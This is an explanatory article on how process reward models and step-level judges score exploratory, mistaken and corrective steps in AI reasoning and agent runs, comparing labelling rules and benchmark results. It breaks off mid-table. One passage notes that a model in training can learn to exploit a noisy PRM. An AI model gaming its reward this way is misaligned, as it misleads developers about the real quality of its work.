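# How step-level judges score exploration, backtracking and recovered mistakes

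## Step-level judging and the kinds of step it can misread

Step-level judging means scoring the individual steps of an AI system's work, instead of or in addition to its final result. The work may be written reasoning about a mathematics problem, or a series of searches, clicks and file edits by an AI agent. Developers use the scores to choose between answers and to train models. Scoring gets difficult when a model makes a mistake partway through, notices it and fixes it. The result is then right, but the record contains a false step and several others that exist only because of it. A judge can count the false step as a failure and also mark down the steps that corrected it.

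### Trajectories

A trajectory is the full sequence of steps that a model produces on one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms and includes everything from reasoning and tool calls to intermediate results and output.

On a mathematics problem, the trajectory is text. Earlier language models wrote a short chain of thought, a few lines that went straight from question to answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that one mistake in this style usually invalidates everything after it, because the model never goes back. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought, in which they explore, check and revise before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, letting an early version write up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) per answer,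 and later twice that. In one sample, the model works on an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, and some way further on writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it goes back to the original equation and starts again.

An agent's trajectory contains the model's messages and the responses it gets from the outside world. For an agent that operates a computer, each step is an action, such as a click at given screen coordinates, followed by a new screenshot. These runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, according to *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for judging them.

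A small arithmetic example will serve throughout. The task is 17 × 24 + 15.

| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Split 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58 (it should be 68) |
| 3 | 340 + 58 = 398 |
| 4 | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68 |
| 5 | 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 6 | 408 + 15 = 423 |

The answer, 423, is right.

Suppose an agent has to save a report as a PDF and email it to a colleague. In one run, it opens the wrong menu, finds no export command, closes the menu and opens the right one. In another, it emails the report to a customer whose name resembles the colleague's, notices the mistake, and sends the report again to the right address. The colleague receives the report in both runs. Opening the wrong menu has no lasting effect, but the customer still has the report. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 agent trajectories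 with human labels on 8,509 steps, gives this difference as a main reason to treat agents differently from mathematics. A model can often undo a reasoning error by backtracking, which means abandoning the current line of work and returning to an earlier point, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### Outcome rewards and step scores

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or end state is right. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with a known one, and in coding, it runs tests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, calls training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". An agent's own report is not enough for an outcome check. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the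 database. The six-step trajectory above earns full marks under any outcome check.

A step-level judge is any model that gives a verdict or a score to each step. Some judges are general language models with written instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses one to audit customer-support agents. The judge reads every thought, tool call and result, checks each step against the company's procedure, and identifies the first step that went wrong. Under its instructions, "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure".

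Other judges are process reward models (PRMs), which developers train specifically to score steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare them with outcome reward models in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For a problem *p* and a trajectory of steps τ₁ to τₙ, an outcome reward model returns one number for the whole trajectory, *r* = *R*(*p*, τ). A PRM returns a number for every step, *rᵢ* = *R*(*p*, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ). In this standard form, it scores step *i* from the problem and the work so far, without access to later steps.

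The best-known early PRM came from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label steps of mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. They trained the PRM on these labels and used it to rank many generated solutions to each problem. The top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Majority voting and a reward model trained on outcomes both did worse.

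Ranking whole solutions requires combining their step scores into one, and the method affects how solutions with corrected mistakes rank. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Yang and colleagues used the score of the last step. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to every sound step in the arithmetic example and 0.10 to step 2. Multiplying gives the trajectory a score of about 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a six-step solution with no mistakes. Using the last step's score gives both solutions 0.95.

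Step scores have uses besides ranking. In guided search, the judge compares several candidates for the next step and the model continues from the best one. Yang and colleagues tried this with eight candidates at a time. A low score has an immediate effect here because the model can't follow up a step that the search discards. Developers also use step scores to filter model-written reasoning before training on it. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward.

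People want step scores mainly because a single pass or fail at the end of a hundred-step run carries little information and doesn't show which steps led to the result. Lightman and colleagues add that step feedback locates the error, is easier for people to interpret, and catches right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PRMs as now central to using extra computation at answer time and to assigning credit to single steps, for agents as well as for written reasoning.

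A judge meant to catch lucky answers has to distinguish them from repaired ones. If the model in the example had never said "wait", had carried 398 forward, and had then written 398 + 15 = 423, its two errors would have cancelled. This trajectory and the repaired one contain the same false product and the same right answer, and an outcome reward would score them the same. A step-level judge should be able to tell them apart if it tracks what happened to the 58.

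The case for step scores is weaker in reinforcement learning than in ranking. Liu and colleagues report that PRMs often beat outcome models at selecting answers, but that outcome rewards sometimes train better policies, partly because a model in training can learn to exploit a noisy PRM. To avoid this kind of exploitation, DeepSeek used neither learned PRMs nor learned outcome models in its reasoning training.

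### Group-based training and the advantage

DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as do most of the experiments discussed later. The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next step, and a rollout is one trajectory sampled from it. For each question, *DeepSeek-R1* samples 16 rollouts and gives each a reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size, with a cap on how far one update can move the policy. If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 are right, each right rollout gets only about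 +0.58. The same trajectory can therefore have a large advantage in one group and a small one in another. With outcome rewards alone, every step of a rollout shares the same advantage, so training reinforces the false product in step 2 exactly as much as the repair in step 4. Step scores can change that, either by altering the reward of the whole rollout or by giving each step its own advantage.

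### Four kinds of step

Arguments about fair scoring tend to run together four kinds of step that look alike on the page.

An exploratory step is a reasonable step that a model takes to gain information or test an approach, without yet knowing whether it will help. Before splitting 17 × 24, the model might have considered writing it as a difference of squares, found that this means squaring 20.5 and 3.5, and dropped the idea. That attempt contains no errors, and neither do most dead ends in CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers there are 1,152 possible paths, and most of them miss the target even though the arithmetic is correct. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, count each dead end as a "mistake", which is harmless in a study of search efficiency but would be harmful in a labelling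 guide. Fan and colleagues use a neutral label, 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, for reasonable steps that achieve little, such as following a valid link that turns out to be dead.

A judge can give a necessary step a low score when it isn't shown what the step leads to. In a household task from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge gave a low score to opening a microwave. The score rose to 0.66 when the judge was also shown the agent heating a mug, and to 0.76 when it was shown the whole trajectory.

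A recovered mistake is a wrong step whose effect the model later removes. Step 2 is an example because it wrongly gives 17 × 4 as 58, but the 58 does not affect the final result of 423. Step 3 is harder to classify because it adds correctly but uses a wrong input, and labelling rules differ on how to treat it. The misdirected email is an unrecovered mistake because the customer's copy remains, even though the agent eventually completed the task.

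Whether a wrong step is exploration or error depends partly on what the model could have known at the time. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collects detours from agent runs, each consisting of a direction taken, an observed failure, and a different direction that completed the task. It excludes any case where the better direction "is only nameable after seeing the failure", which leaves choices that a more perceptive agent would have avoided. By that standard, an agent that opens the wrong menu in an unfamiliar program is exploring, unless the export button it needed was already visible, in which case it has made a minor mistake.

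Corrective steps identify or undo an earlier mistake, or replace an approach that failed. Step 4 finds the false product, and step 5 redoes the sum that depended on it. Closing the wrong menu is also corrective. Several labelling schemes explicitly give credit for such steps. Fan and colleagues give +1 to a step that spots an earlier error and acts on it, the same label they give to ordinary progress. Wan and colleagues have a separate class for steps that reverse an earlier wrong action.

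The last kind is the reflective step that finds no error. A reflective step checks or reconsiders earlier work. Step 4 does this and also makes a correction, but if the model had divided 408 by 24 after step 6 and confirmed that it gets 17, that step would have been reflective without correcting anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that over 90% of reflections left the existing answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

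Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer to the whole question and the next. Their figures therefore exclude repairs made before the first candidate answer, such as step 4, and do not show how often models fix mistakes along the way. The 90% also includes checks that reaffirmed a wrong answer, so an unchanged answer does not mean that there was no mistake to find.

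A judge can't tell these kinds of step apart by their wording. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that reconsideration in DeepSeek's models often begins with "wait" or "alternatively", and the same word can open a real repair, an idle check or a change of approach. In DeepSeek's square-root sample, the algebra printed before the triple "wait" is correct, and the model was dropping a messy approach, not fixing a visible error.

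### Two complaints

Critics of step-level judging make two separate complaints about repaired work. One is that the judge penalizes the original mistake even though the model repaired it, so step 2 lowers the score of a trajectory that ended well. The other is that the judge marks down the repair itself, giving steps 4 to 6 low scores although every line of them is true. Yang and colleagues trace this second problem to the practice of treating everything after the first error as wrong, which suited short chains of thought. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a rationale for the practice: steps after an error inherit it, so there is no clear answer to whether one of them is correct on its own. That is reasonable for step 3, which uses the 58, but hard to apply to step 4, which discards it.

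Either complaint can apply to a judge without the other. A judge that marks step 2 wrong and steps 4 to 6 right penalizes the mistake but credits the repair. Another judge might excuse step 2 because the answer came out right, but penalize the recomputation as needless repetition.

A judge that marks step 4 wrong makes a factual error, because 17 × 4 is 68. Step 2 really is wrong, so the only possible objection to marking it wrong is to how developers use the label. Some developers penalize repaired mistakes on purpose. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer, but it counts a continuation as a failure if it succeeds only by correcting that step. The rationale is that a false step would otherwise be labeled correct whenever the model was good enough to fix it.

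## What the judge sees and the rules it labels by

Developers choose how much of the trajectory a judge reads and, separately, the rule that defines a wrong step. These choices determine whether the judge marks down step 2 of the arithmetic example, step 4, or neither.

### Three views of a step

In the narrowest view, the judge sees only the step it is scoring. It will catch step 2, since 17 × 4 is not 58 in any context. It will pass step 3, because 340 + 58 does equal 398, even though the 58 is wrong. It will also pass the other steps, which are all true, so the error that step 3 inherits is the only one it misses. But it can't recognize what kind of step it is scoring. The line "17 × 4 is 68" might repair a mistake, check a result that was already right, or state the product for the first time. Similarly, an abandoned attempt with correct algebra looks like any other correct algebra.

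An agent's action often means nothing by itself. A click at coordinates 128, 453 may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what was on the screen. Wan and colleagues' system therefore has a component that reads the screenshot taken before each click and records which element the click hit.

Where a step begins and ends also matters. If the model had written "17 × 4 = 58, no, 68" on one line, the mistake and its repair would form a single step with a correct result, and under most rules it would not count as an error. Developers commonly split reasoning into steps at blank lines. Yang and colleagues argue that this breaks up connected thoughts and produces too many steps in a long chain of thought. They had a language model re-split about 2,000 solutions into larger units, then trained their solution-writing model to produce such units. Larger steps can hide quick self-corrections, so the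 judge is left mainly with the slower ones.

A standard PRM reads the prefix, which is the step and everything before it. The judge can therefore trace the 58 in step 3 back to a false product, and can recognize step 4 as a correction because it contradicts step 2 and is right. It can also identify the division of 408 by 24 after step 6 as a check that finds no error. For an exploratory step, the prefix shows the information the model had at the time, which the judge needs to decide whether the attempt was reasonable.

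The prefix does not show what happens after a mistake. The repaired trajectory and the lucky one, whose two errors cancel out, are identical through step 3 and first differ at step 4. A judge that reads only the prefix must therefore give steps 2 and 3 the same scores in both.

Judges that see the same prefix may still estimate different things, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) points out. For a question *q*, a PRM in the strict sense estimates whether a step is correct, *r*(*sᵢ*, *q*) = *p*(*sᵢ* is correct | *q*). A value model estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point. After step 2, the correctness score should be low, but the value can stay high if the model usually corrects its mistakes. According to the paper, the two kinds of judge share an architecture and differ in their training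 labels. The labelling rule therefore determines whether a judge learns to estimate correctness or value.

For agents, developers also have to decide whether the judge sees the result of the step it is scoring. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test for judges of tool-using agents, shows the judge the instruction, all earlier actions and responses, and two candidates for the next action, but not the response to either candidate. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for computer-using agents from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, includes the screen after the action in its definition of a correct step. Without the response, following a dead link can look sensible, because only the response reveals that the link is dead.

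Hindsight judging means scoring a step after reading the whole trajectory. Wan and colleagues turn the trajectory into a text timeline with two entries per step, one for the action and one for the change on the screen, and classify every step from the complete timeline. Only the later steps show that the 58 never reached the final answer, or that the customer still has a copy of the misdirected report.

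A judge that guides a search can't use hindsight, because the later steps don't exist yet. Long trajectories are also harder for a judge to read. Wan and colleagues tested another judge on cases that a single screenshot could settle. Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, fell from 68 to 61 as they added more screenshots from the same trajectory, even though the decisive one was always included.

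Knowing how an attempt turned out can also change the standard for judging it. Opening the wrong menu in an unfamiliar program looks worse once the judge has seen where the export button was. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a study of 2,518 agent runs. Their annotators see the whole run but count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. Wan and colleagues use a stricter test for detours. Their prompt asks whether "an ideal agent who knows the correct approach" would have taken the step. Opening the wrong menu fails that test, although their yes-or-no labels don't count such a detour as an error.

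Labelers often have information that the judge trained on their labels lacks. Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the right final answer, which the PRM never gets. Scoring a step's correctness is harder without that answer, but it is still the PRM's task. The task changes if a label depends on later steps. Suppose a labeler excuses an error in step 2 because step 4 repairs it. A PRM trained on this label has to score step 2 before step 4 exists, so it learns to predict whether the model will repair the error, and its score moves from measuring correctness toward measuring value.

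### The example under each rule

The table labels the six steps under each rule in use. Monte Carlo labelling and the "raises the chance of success" criterion need the model's success rate from each point, so the table uses invented rates. Suppose a program runs eight fresh continuations from each point. Seven reach 423 from the question alone, eight after step 1, six after step 2, five after step 3, and eight after each of steps 4, 5 and 6.

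| Rule | 1: split | 2: 17 × 4 = 58 | 3: 340 + 58 | 4: "Wait" | 5: 340 + 68 | 6: 408 + 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-error, labelling stops | right | wrong | none | none | none | none |
| First-error, rest counts as wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Error propagation and cessation | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Three-way label | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
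| Harm-based | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Raises the chance of success | right | wrong | wrong | right | no change | no change |
| Monte Carlo, soft | 8/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Monte Carlo, hard | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Copied outcome | right | right | right | right | right | right |

### The first-error rule

The first-error rule goes back to PRM800K, OpenAI's 2023 collection of step labels. Lightman and colleagues showed labelers a finished solution and ended the task at the first step marked negative. Under their instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also makes progress, and negative otherwise. When they scored solutions, counting neutral steps as positive worked best, so a dead end without errors did not lower a solution's score.

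They stopped at the first mistake for two reasons. The first was to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a wrong solution, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and a first-error label adds only its location. Labeling later steps would have given step-level training a larger information advantage. The second reason was to limit the labelers' work. Without an answer key, checking a solution already means finding its first mistake, so marking the location takes little extra work.

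Neither reason implies that the steps after a mistake are wrong. PRM800K has no labels for those steps, so the score a PRM trained this way gives step 4 depends on how it generalizes from other labelled steps. The harsher version of the rule instead treats every later step as wrong, so it marks down steps 4 to 6.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a judge applies the rule. The judge reads a solution and returns the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. Labeling stops at that error because a later step can be valid in itself and still rest on a false premise.

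One of their 3,400 cases shows the difficulty. The task is to find *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and gets −28°. Its next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but leads to the wrong answer, 28, instead of 152. The human annotators marked the false identity but left open whether the true step after it is correct.

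The rule suited short chains of thought, in which models rarely went back to fix their mistakes. Yang and colleagues explain that a PRM for such solutions needed to recognize only two kinds of transition, from a correct step to another correct step and from a correct step to an incorrect one. Solutions in *ProcessBench* average between five and nine steps, which leaves little room to correct a mistake. If a developer also multiplies the step scores together, one low score makes the whole solution's score low, so labels on later steps would make little difference.

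In long chains of thought, models often return to correct steps after an error, but the rule can't record this. It labels both the repaired trajectory and the lucky one as having an error at step 2. Zheng and colleagues found errors in many solutions with correct final answers, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. Their labels don't distinguish errors the model repaired from errors that cancelled out or gaps in the argument that didn't affect the answer.

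Developers still use the first-error rule for agents. For part of their benchmark, Li and colleagues have an agent attempt complete tasks and keep only the failed runs. A language model then compares each failed run with a reference solution, marks the first incorrect step and proposes a better action. The judge under test has to prefer the proposed action to the one the agent took. Because successful runs are left out, mistakes that the agent fixed before succeeding never become test cases. In a failed run, the agent may fix its first mistake and fail because of a later one, but the rule still attributes the failure to the first.

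For the rest of their benchmark, Li and colleagues start the agent at some point along the reference solution and have it choose one action. They treat an action that differs from the reference as a candidate mistake. They acknowledge that the reference isn't the only valid way to do the task, so this method could mislabel a reasonable alternative or an exploratory step. They have three language models check each case, and people review a sample of the cases where the models disagree.

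Rahman and colleagues report that roughly half of the steps immediately after an agent's mistake are acceptable, so the assumption that everything after a mistake is wrong fits agents badly. The step right after a wrong one is also wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% of the time in computer use. Errors do spread, since the rates after a correct step are only 3.0% and 5.3%. The share of acceptable steps is high partly because the study never counts merely reading a file or a screen as an error.

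### Error propagation, error cessation and the neutral label

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error rule with two rules for long chains of thought. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on earlier incorrect steps and neither corrects them nor starts a new approach. Under error cessation, a step that follows incorrect ones is right if it corrects them or starts a new, error-free approach. They instructed a language model to use both rules when labelling the data for their PRM.

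The two rules settle the question that *ProcessBench* leaves open. Step 3 is wrong because it uses the 58, and step 4 is right because it rejects that number. Step 2 is still wrong, so the rules address the complaint that judges mark down repairs, but not the complaint that they penalize mistakes that are later repaired.

Under error propagation, the label on a reflective step depends on the state of the work at that point. Suppose that after step 3 the model had written "Let me check: 340 + 58 is 398, yes." This step would be labeled wrong because it builds on the false product without correcting it. The same kind of check on 340 + 68 = 408 would be labeled right. This is defensible, since a check that overlooks the real mistake leaves the model on the wrong path. It also means that a judge can't learn from these labels to reward or punish checking in itself.

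Fan and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents. Once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that the mistake does not affect. For example, if the agent emails a report to the wrong person, never notices, and goes on to book a meeting room, the booking can still earn +1.

On the arithmetic example, Fan and colleagues' three-way label gives the same result as propagation and cessation, but it differs on exploratory steps, which it labels neutral (0). They argue that an agent often can't know the limits of its environment in advance and has to learn them by trial and error, so labelers should not penalize the search for information. Neutral steps also include restatements that add no insight, which covers many idle checks. Repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy, however, gets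 −1. For example, opening the wrong menu once would be neutral, but opening it again in the hope of a different result would get −1.

PRM800K also had three labels, but its neutral label mainly served to postpone a decision about ambiguous steps. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, 0 is a definite judgment that a step is unproductive but not harmful.

### Harm-based labelling

Under a harm-based rule, mistakes that have no consequences don't count as errors. In CUAStepBench, the benchmark that Wan and colleagues built to test judges of computer-using agents, human labelers mark a step as wrong only if it harms the final outcome or a later step uses its wrong result. A step where the agent takes a detour or misses a warning counts as correct if the agent then recovers.

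Under a literal reading of this rule, step 2 fails even though the final answer is right, because step 3 uses the 58. Step 3 passes because no later step uses the 398. If the model had corrected the product before adding anything to it, step 2 would have passed too. A step with a mistake therefore fails if the model builds on the mistake before correcting it, even if the model later repairs it completely.

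For agents, a harm-based rule's labels depend on what counts as the final result. In a narrow sense, the task is done because the colleague has the report, and the misdirected email didn't harm that result. *CUARewardBench* judges whole runs by a broader standard. A run fails if it leaves unintended changes that someone would have to correct, but extra clicks that change nothing don't matter. Under that standard, the email to the customer spoils the result, so a harm-based rule would mark it as wrong but would still pass the wrong menu.

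To apply this rule, labelers have to know which results later steps used. A PRM that sees only the prefix could learn at most how often a given kind of mistake does harm.

### Chances of success and Monte Carlo labels

*CUARewardBench* defines a correct step by its effect on the agent's prospects. If *oᵢ* is the screen before action *aᵢ* and *oᵢ₊₁* is the screen after it, the action is correct when

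*p*(success | *oᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ*) > *p*(success | *oᵢ*)

A step is incorrect when it lowers the probability of success and redundant when it leaves that probability unchanged. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so a correction earns credit for improving a bad one. With the invented counts, step 2 lowers the chance of success from 8/8 to 6/8 and step 4 raises it from 5/8 to 8/8. The benchmark therefore includes bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones.

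If a developer used the size of each change as a score, repaired mistakes would balance out. The changes in the example (+1/8, −2/8, −1/8, +3/8, 0 and 0) add up to +1/8, the difference between the chance at the end and at the start. This holds for any trajectory, because each step's starting chance cancels the previous step's final one. The balance disappears if the developer keeps only the sign of each change. Then the example has two good steps and two bad ones, and a mistake that took several steps to make but one step to fix would come out negative.

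Oddly, the definition counts steps 5 and 6 as redundant even though they are necessary, because the model was already certain to succeed by then and they did not change its chances. In practice, annotators did not calculate probabilities. They found redundant actions hard to identify reliably and mostly left them out, along with ordinary steps. The benchmark has labels for 346 key actions, chosen because they either help a lot without being obvious or do a lot of damage while looking reasonable.

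Monte Carlo labelling estimates such probabilities by sampling. The method became widely known through Math-Shepherd, a 2024 project that labelled mathematics solutions without human annotators. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a program takes the trajectory up to a given step, samples *N* continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. If *M* of them do, the soft label is *M*/*N*. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds. Both labels depend on the chance of success after the step, not before it. They are based on continuations the model might have written, so they don't show whether the actual trajectory repaired its mistake.

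Monte Carlo labelling can pass a mistaken step because the continuations have a chance to fix it. This is the opposite of the first-error rule's problem, which is that it can fail correct steps because they come after a mistake. With hard labels, a step passes if even one continuation succeeds, so a mistake that the model repairs with probability *p* passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ over N continuations. With eight continuations, a mistake passes about 90% of the time if the repair rate is one in four, and 57% of the time if it is one in ten. A soft label, such as the 6/8 for step 2, still partly reflects the mistake, but less so as models get better at correcting themselves.

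This result is reasonable for a value model, because a model that will probably fix its mistake is still likely to reach the right answer. It becomes an error when developers use the label to judge whether the step was correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to make the label reflect correctness by using a stricter count that gives no credit for such repairs.

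The method can also mark a correct step as wrong if the model that writes the continuations is too weak to finish the problem. Yang and colleagues had two models of similar size label the same 1,000 solutions, and the models agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer. The method also takes a lot of computing when solutions are long. Labelling nearly a million steps with eight continuations each took about 23,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

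### Copying the outcome to every step

The simplest rule, described by Chen and colleagues, copies the verdict on the final answer to every step. All six steps of the example are therefore labelled right, as are all the steps of the lucky trajectory. If a trajectory's only slip comes at the very end, all its steps are labelled wrong. The method needs no extra continuations, and a value model can learn from the labels because steps that usually lead to failure will mostly be labelled wrong. Chen and colleagues consider the resulting estimates less accurate than Monte Carlo ones.

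Lightman and colleagues make a version of this assumption even in their work on step-level labels. They reason that, for a correct solution, outcome and step-level supervision provide the same information, "namely that every step is correct". That was a fair approximation for solutions without self-correction, but a long chain of thought can reach the right answer after several false steps.

Rahman and colleagues train Scout, a small model that locates mistakes in agent runs, with a reward that depends partly on whether a run is "correct". On a correct run, Scout earns the step-level part of the reward, which makes up 70% of the total, only if it marks every step as correct. A run counts as correct if no step carries an error label, whether or not the agent solved the task. The 1,328 "all-correct" runs in the training data therefore exclude solved runs with a labeled mistake, so this rule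 does not penalize Scout for pointing out a labeled mistake that the agent later repaired. Solved runs with mistakes are fairly common in the wider study, where 343 of the 2,518 runs solved the task despite a mistake that annotators had marked.

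## Evidence from long chains of thought

Short solutions contain few repaired mistakes, so a PRM trained on them may score such mistakes badly. Yang and colleagues checked this before they built their own PRM. They collected two sets of mathematics solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step is right and one in which each solution contains mistakes that the model later corrected. Then they measured how often three published PRMs judged the solutions to be correct.

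| PRM | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three accepted fewer of the repaired solutions, and Math-Shepherd rejected almost three-quarters of them. Every solution in both sets is correct, so the test counts only wrongful rejections, and a judge that approved everything would score 1.00 on each set. Qwen's small gap could mean that it handles repairs well or just that it rarely rejects anything.

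It is also unclear why the PRMs rejected repaired solutions. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they turned step scores into a verdict on a whole solution. If one low score was enough to reject a solution, a PRM could have rejected a repaired one because it correctly gave the original mistake a low score. If they used the last step's score, as in their ranking experiments, a rejection means that the score stayed low even after the repair. They also don't report matching the two sets for length or difficulty. Models probably make and repair more mistakes on harder problems, so problem difficulty may explain some of the gap.

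### Step-level accuracy

A second test shows which PRMs were lenient. It covers the individual steps of 800 solutions, with labels from OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators. Precision is the share of approved steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM approves. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the PRMs in the table on public datasets.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
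|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |
| New PRM, propagation and cessation labels | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |

Qwen approves 97% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it approves are wrong. Much of its good result on repaired solutions therefore comes from leniency. Skywork and Math-Shepherd are too strict and reject almost two-thirds of the correct steps.

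The three lenient PRMs may be detecting very little. The one fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd data approves nearly every correct step, but its precision is only 0.613, so at most about 61% of the steps in the test are correct. If the share is 61%, a judge that approved every step would have an F1 of 0.76, about the same as each of the three PRMs.

Two of the PRMs were trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, but they err in opposite directions. One approves 99% of the correct steps and the other 38%, so the labelling rule can't fully explain their errors. The underlying model and the score at which a step counts as wrong also matter. The test pools all steps, so it doesn't show whether PRMs reject corrective steps more often than ordinary ones.

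### What labels after the first error add

To train the new PRM, Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million samples with propagation and cessation labels. The labelling needed a strong model, even though the model could see the correct answer. Human checkers accepted a step judgment only if both the verdict and the reason for it were sound. They accepted 96.3% of o1's judgments, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

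One labelled solution compares the average speeds of five runners. In step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. In step 6, it ranks the runners using this number. Steps 7 and 8 begin with "Wait", and in each the model rechecks the work but confirms the wrong number. In step 9, it finds the mistake, and the solution ends with the right runner. o1 labelled steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 right. First-error labels would have stopped at step 5, leaving out both the failed checks and the successful one.

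On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, the new PRM chose a correct solution from 64 candidates 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem US competition, it tied for first with Math-Shepherd at eight right answers each, even though Math-Shepherd had rejected the most repaired solutions. Ranking depends only on relative scores, so a PRM can give every repaired solution a low score and still choose well, as long as it gives wrong solutions even lower scores.

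To test whether the labels after the first error caused the gain, Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on the same solutions but cut off the labels at the first error. They trained another with the same cutoff and enough extra solutions to match the original number of labels. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each PRM chose a correct answer.

| Test and number of candidates | Cut off at first error | Cut off, same number of labels | All labels |
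|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 16 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| MATH500, 32 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 64 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024, 8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024, 16 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024, 32 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| AIME 2024, 64 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

On MATH500, using all the labels gives an average gain of 1.2 percentage points over the simple cutoff, but the gain disappears when the number of labels is matched. The later labels helped because they supplied more training data per solution, and labels from other solutions helped just as much. On AIME 2024, using all the labels still scores higher, but only by one or two problems out of 30.

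The comparison with Monte Carlo labelling is more favorable to propagation and cessation labels. Both PRMs were trained on the same solutions, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the PRM trained on propagation and cessation labels picked a correct one 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. The lead was larger on solutions by a Llama model, at 51.8% to 43.6%. But Monte Carlo labelling can mark correct steps as wrong and wrong steps as correct, so the lead may not come from giving credit for repairs.

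Yang and colleagues also report that their PRM's advantage grows with the amount of reflection in the solutions, which they measure by counting words such as "rethink" and "reconsider".

| Test | Reflection words per solution | Tokens per solution | Lead over average of other PRMs | Lead over best other PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 2.5 | 2,339 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
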